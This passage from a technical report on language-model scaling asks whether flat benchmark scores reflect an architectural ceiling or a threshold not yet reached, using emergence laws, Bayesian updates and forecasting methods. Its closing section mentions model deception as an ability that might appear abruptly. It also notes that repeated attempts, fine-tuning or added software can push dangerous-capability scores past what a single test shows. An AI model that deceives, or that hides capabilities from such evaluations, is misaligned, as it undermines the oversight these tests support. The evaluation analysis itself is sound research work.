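The most direct test is to compare models of different sizes from one family that share their training text, tokeniser and general design. If scores rise clearly above guessing as size increases, the ceiling explanation is wrong for that family. If scores stay flat, a phase change becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how much of the plausible range for its threshold size the new models cover.

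A narrow range of models can hide a trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two sets of results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The results from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters showed no trend, but the results covering a wider range of loss did. A family of models can also be too narrow in other ways, for instance if its models grow wider but never deeper, or if they were all trained on the same small amount of text.

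Researchers can also test the ceiling explanation by changing the architecture or the training objective while keeping the model's size fixed. If a second design succeeds with the same data, the same number of parameters and equally careful tuning, the first design makes the task harder. This doesn't prove that the first design has a ceiling, since a larger version of it might also succeed. Researchers should change only one thing at a time, which the U-PaLM experiment did not do.

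Lourie, Cho and colleagues show how much care it takes to compare architectures. They compared transformers that rescale their vectors before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) with those that do so afterwards (post-norm). At 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, they tried 128 settings for pre-norm and between 128 and 512 for post-norm, which was harder to tune. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested.

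When the fitted curves were extended to much larger models, the better design depended on an assumption about final loss. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if the two designs could have different final losses, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had to approach the same one. The final loss lies far beyond the data, and independent samples of runs gave very different estimates of it, so experiments on small models can't show which design would be better at frontier scale.

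### Written steps and longer problems

Letting a model write out its steps is easy, but it changes the task. If a model guesses when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it can write, it can evidently carry out the individual steps. If the task also has many steps that depend on one another, the model likely failed at first because it had too few layers. This supports a limit on what a model of that depth can answer immediately, but doesn't show whether a deeper model could succeed without writing out the steps.

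Testing a model by having it write out its steps can mislead in both directions. Worked examples in the prompt may supply the method, as they seem to have done for some BIG-bench tasks, and success then overstates what the model can do unaided. A small model may write nonsense and score lower than it did without the steps, even though it could solve the task another way. If a capable model writes sensible steps and still scores no better than guessing, it more likely lacks knowledge or practice than layers.

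The last test varies the length of the problem and compares the result with a proved bound, where one exists. A model limited by its depth should be nearly perfect up to some length and then fail, and adding layers should extend that length much more than adding width. If small errors build up over the steps instead, accuracy falls gradually as problems get longer. For example, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will solve about 37 percent of 100-step problems and 5 percent of 300-step ones.

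Proofs that transformers are limited in tracking state apply only to inputs that are long relative to the number of layers. If a large transformer can't follow three swaps, the cause must be something else. Very few tasks have a proven limit of this kind, and recognising sarcasm, for example, has none.

### Fine-tuning as a way to see further ahead

When a larger model is too expensive to train, fine-tuning a smaller one may indicate how the larger one would perform. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started from models that all score at chance on a task when prompted, and tried to predict the point at which later models would score above chance. They found that fine-tuning on the task shifts this point toward weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples shift it further.

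They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss, L, and described the scaling curve as a level stretch followed by a straight rise:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the level of the flat part, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. A weak model has a loss above E, so the second term is zero. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, the point of emergence follows what the researchers call an emergence law:

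E(D) = C + k × (log D)^α

The researchers estimate the constants C, k and α by fitting the scores of many fine-tuned models. To forecast a prompted model's result, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

Invented constants show how this works. Let C be 1.7, k be 0.05 and α be 1, with natural logarithms:

| Examples | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (fine-tuned) | 2.13 |
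| 500 (fine-tuned) | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.78 |

If a researcher's best model has a loss of 1.9, it will do no better than guessing when she prompts it. But she can still obtain results like those in the first two rows, because models with a loss of 1.9 to 2.0 do better than guessing after fine-tuning on either amount of data. By fitting the law to such results, she can forecast that prompted models will start to do better than guessing at a loss of 1.78.

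Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open transformers with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. On all four tasks, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at or near guessing level when prompted, and the two larger models rose above it before training ended. The researchers fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter models alone and used the larger ones to check the forecast.

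The forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss on every task. By the rule that doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by about 0.95, an error of 0.1 at a loss of 2 corresponds to roughly one doubling. To see how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues then removed the best of the small models, a few at a time, until the forecasts failed:

| Task | What it tests | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used in the fit |
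|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These figures are for the earliest successful forecast, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Three of the small models had technically passed the GSM8K threshold, although they scored below 3 percent. The forecast was still accurate with those models excluded.

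The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, had a success rate of 0.16 percent. After fine-tuning the three LLaMA 2 models, they forecast that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model on which to test this forecast.

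The method assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. This held for OpenLLaMA, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that, on the Chinese exam set C-Eval, their smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones with the same loss. Snell and colleagues tested only transformers, so the law may not apply to other architectures.

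### Why failure after fine-tuning says little

If a fine-tuned model succeeds and the tester has ruled out shortcuts, the architecture can do the task, so there is no ceiling at that size. One shortcut on GSM8K is to always give the most common answer in the training set, which scores 2.6 percent.

A failed fine-tuning run is much less informative. Fine-tuning moves the threshold but doesn't remove it, so a weak enough model will still guess afterwards. The weakest models in the OpenLLaMA experiments still guessed, although later models of the same design succeeded. There may also be too little fine-tuning data, or training may miss a solution that exists, as it did for the transformers that never found the handmade weights for parity. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

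Suppose a researcher gives equal odds to a ceiling and to a threshold at some larger size. Under a ceiling, fine-tuning always fails. If she thinks it would also fail 60 percent of the time when a threshold lies ahead, a failure should lower her probability for the threshold from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 percent

If the model is so small that fine-tuning would fail 90 percent of the time anyway, the probability falls only to 47 percent.

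The emergence law can't be used to detect a ceiling directly either, because its formula always gives some value of E. The only sign of a ceiling could be a forecast lower than any loss that models of this kind can reach on the available text.

### How much a flat result should change one's mind

The same reasoning applies to further flat results at larger sizes. Start again with equal odds, as for the forecaster in the first section, but spread the threshold evenly over the next four factors of ten in scale instead of ten. After one factor of ten with no improvement, a quarter of the possible thresholds are gone. The probability of a threshold is then

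(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43 percent

After two it is 33 percent, and after three it is 20 percent. In general, if p is the starting probability of a threshold and F is the share of its range that the flat results have ruled out, the new probability is

p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

Other starting assumptions give very different answers:

| Starting assumption | Start | After one flat factor of ten | After two | After three |
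|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, spread evenly over four factors | 50% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Equal odds, spread evenly over ten factors | 50% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
| Equal odds, over four factors with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent | 50% | 38% | 23% | 9% |
| Threshold 80% likely, spread evenly over four factors | 80% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Threshold 20% likely, spread evenly over four factors | 20% | 16% | 11% | 6% |

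If a score stays flat through a thousandfold increase in scale, the probability of a threshold at larger scale could be from 6 to 50 percent, depending on the researcher's prior beliefs. Past cases can narrow this range a little. The next large model raised scores above chance on 42 of 87 flat BIG-bench tasks, which is a reason to give more weight to a threshold within the next tenfold increase.

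In the first row of the table, each flat result makes it less likely that a threshold exists but raises the chance that the next tenfold increase will bring success. That chance is 12.5 percent at the start and 14, 17 and 20 percent after one, two and three flat results. It rises because fewer places remain where a threshold could be, if there is one. A laboratory with these beliefs therefore has no reason to find the next run less promising than the last, although it will cost ten times as much.

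Flat results also can't distinguish a ceiling from other obstacles that scale doesn't remove, such as a poor tokeniser or missing data. If a threshold, a ceiling and some other obstacle each start with a probability of one third, then after three tenfold increases in scale with no improvement, the threshold falls to 11 percent and the other two rise to 44 percent each. Those two will stay equal however many more flat results follow, because both predict exactly the same curve. Only the tests that change something other than scale can tell them apart.

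### Why points before a sharp break are not enough

Better curve-fitting can't remove the need for assumptions of this kind. Caballero and colleagues showed why with their formula for curves that bend. For a curve that is flat before its only bend, the distance of the score from its final level is proportional to

(1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

where x is the scale, d is the position of the bend, c is the steepness afterwards and f is how gradual the bend is. Take a point halfway to the bend, with c at 1. If the bend is gradual (f = 1), the expression equals 0.67, a large change from its starting value of 1. If the bend is sharp (f = 0.1), it equals 0.9999. The coming bend has altered the score by one part in ten thousand, and no ordinary test could detect that.

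Caballero and colleagues could forecast performance on four-digit addition only when they had real results from well past the bend. They then repeated the fit on simulated data without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, and still needed points from almost at the bend. Removing the noise let them forecast from closer to the bend, but not from well before it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped. The 46 tasks aren't a random sample, and small changes of method can move a task from one group to another. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number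 of answer choices.

### Newer forecasting methods

Several later methods are more accurate, but most of them avoid flat curves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from training compute, C. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If Q is the result, their law is

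−log Q = A / C^α

The study fitted the two constants, A and α, separately for each of 12 tests, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. But it excluded every result within 5 points of guessing as too noisy, so a curve that stayed flat in that range would leave nothing to fit.

Xu and colleagues predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight tests with an average error of 1.55 percent. They had smaller models answer each question 100 times, grouped questions whose pass rates rose similarly, and fitted a curve to each group. They set aside the groups that were still at guessing level and estimated the score on the whole test from the rest.

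That last step uses a curve that must reach 100 percent on the whole test when the score on the predictable questions reaches 100 percent, so the method assumes that models will eventually answer the hard questions too. That may be a good assumption for a test whose questions are all of one kind, but it rules out the possibility that the architecture can't solve some of them.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on records of many earlier training runs. The network uses a model's scores from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to forecast the remaining scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. It forecasts only the rest of a run already under way, so it doesn't predict how a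 model ten times larger would perform.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes three ways to get information about models that score near zero. The tester can give hints taken from a correct solution, which separates weak models that would otherwise all fail. The tester can also sample many answers to each question, which takes more compute. Finally, the forecaster can use results from other developers' models. Held (2026) did this for the Delphi series, in which all the smaller models scored at chance, by using outside models to work out how accuracy depends on loss. This last approach works only if another developer's model has already succeeded, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

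### Flat scores on tests of dangerous capabilities

The difference between the two explanations matters most for abilities that developers hope a model lacks. Snell and colleagues mention deception, help with biological threats and writing malicious software as abilities that might appear abruptly, and note that policymakers would need time to prepare.

A flat score on a test of such an ability gives some assurance about the models tested, under the conditions of the test. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3 percent. But the user of a released model may not stop at one attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attacks and difficult tasks that usually fail the first time can approach a success rate of 100 percent when repeated. If each attempt independently succeeds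 with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts could still score zero on a test of 100 tasks. Its chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 independent attempts and 99 percent after 500. The user must be able to recognise a success, which is easy for a program meant to break into a computer, because it either works or doesn't, and harder for a laboratory procedure.

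The score is also weak evidence of how the same model would perform under other conditions. Fine-tuning, written reasoning and better surrounding software all raised scores in the cases above without changing the model's size. To be confident about what a determined user could do with the model, a tester has to include these methods in the test.

Predictions about the next model are even less certain. Snell and colleagues forecast about two to four times ahead in compute, which is less than the roughly eightfold increase from GPT-3 to PaLM. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached a thousand times ahead, but only for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show. They suggest that high-stakes decisions may need forecasts that far ahead for abilities that have not yet appeared.

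Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can give an earlier warning, because fine-tuned models start scoring above chance at a smaller size than prompted ones do. If the fine-tuned models fail too, the ability is probably further off, but the developer still has no proof of a ceiling. The theorems about fixed-depth transformers offer little reassurance, since they concern immediate answers and a user can let the model write out its steps. In the example with equal odds and four tenfold increases, a score that stays flat through the first three still leaves a 20 percent chance that the ability will appear with the fourth.
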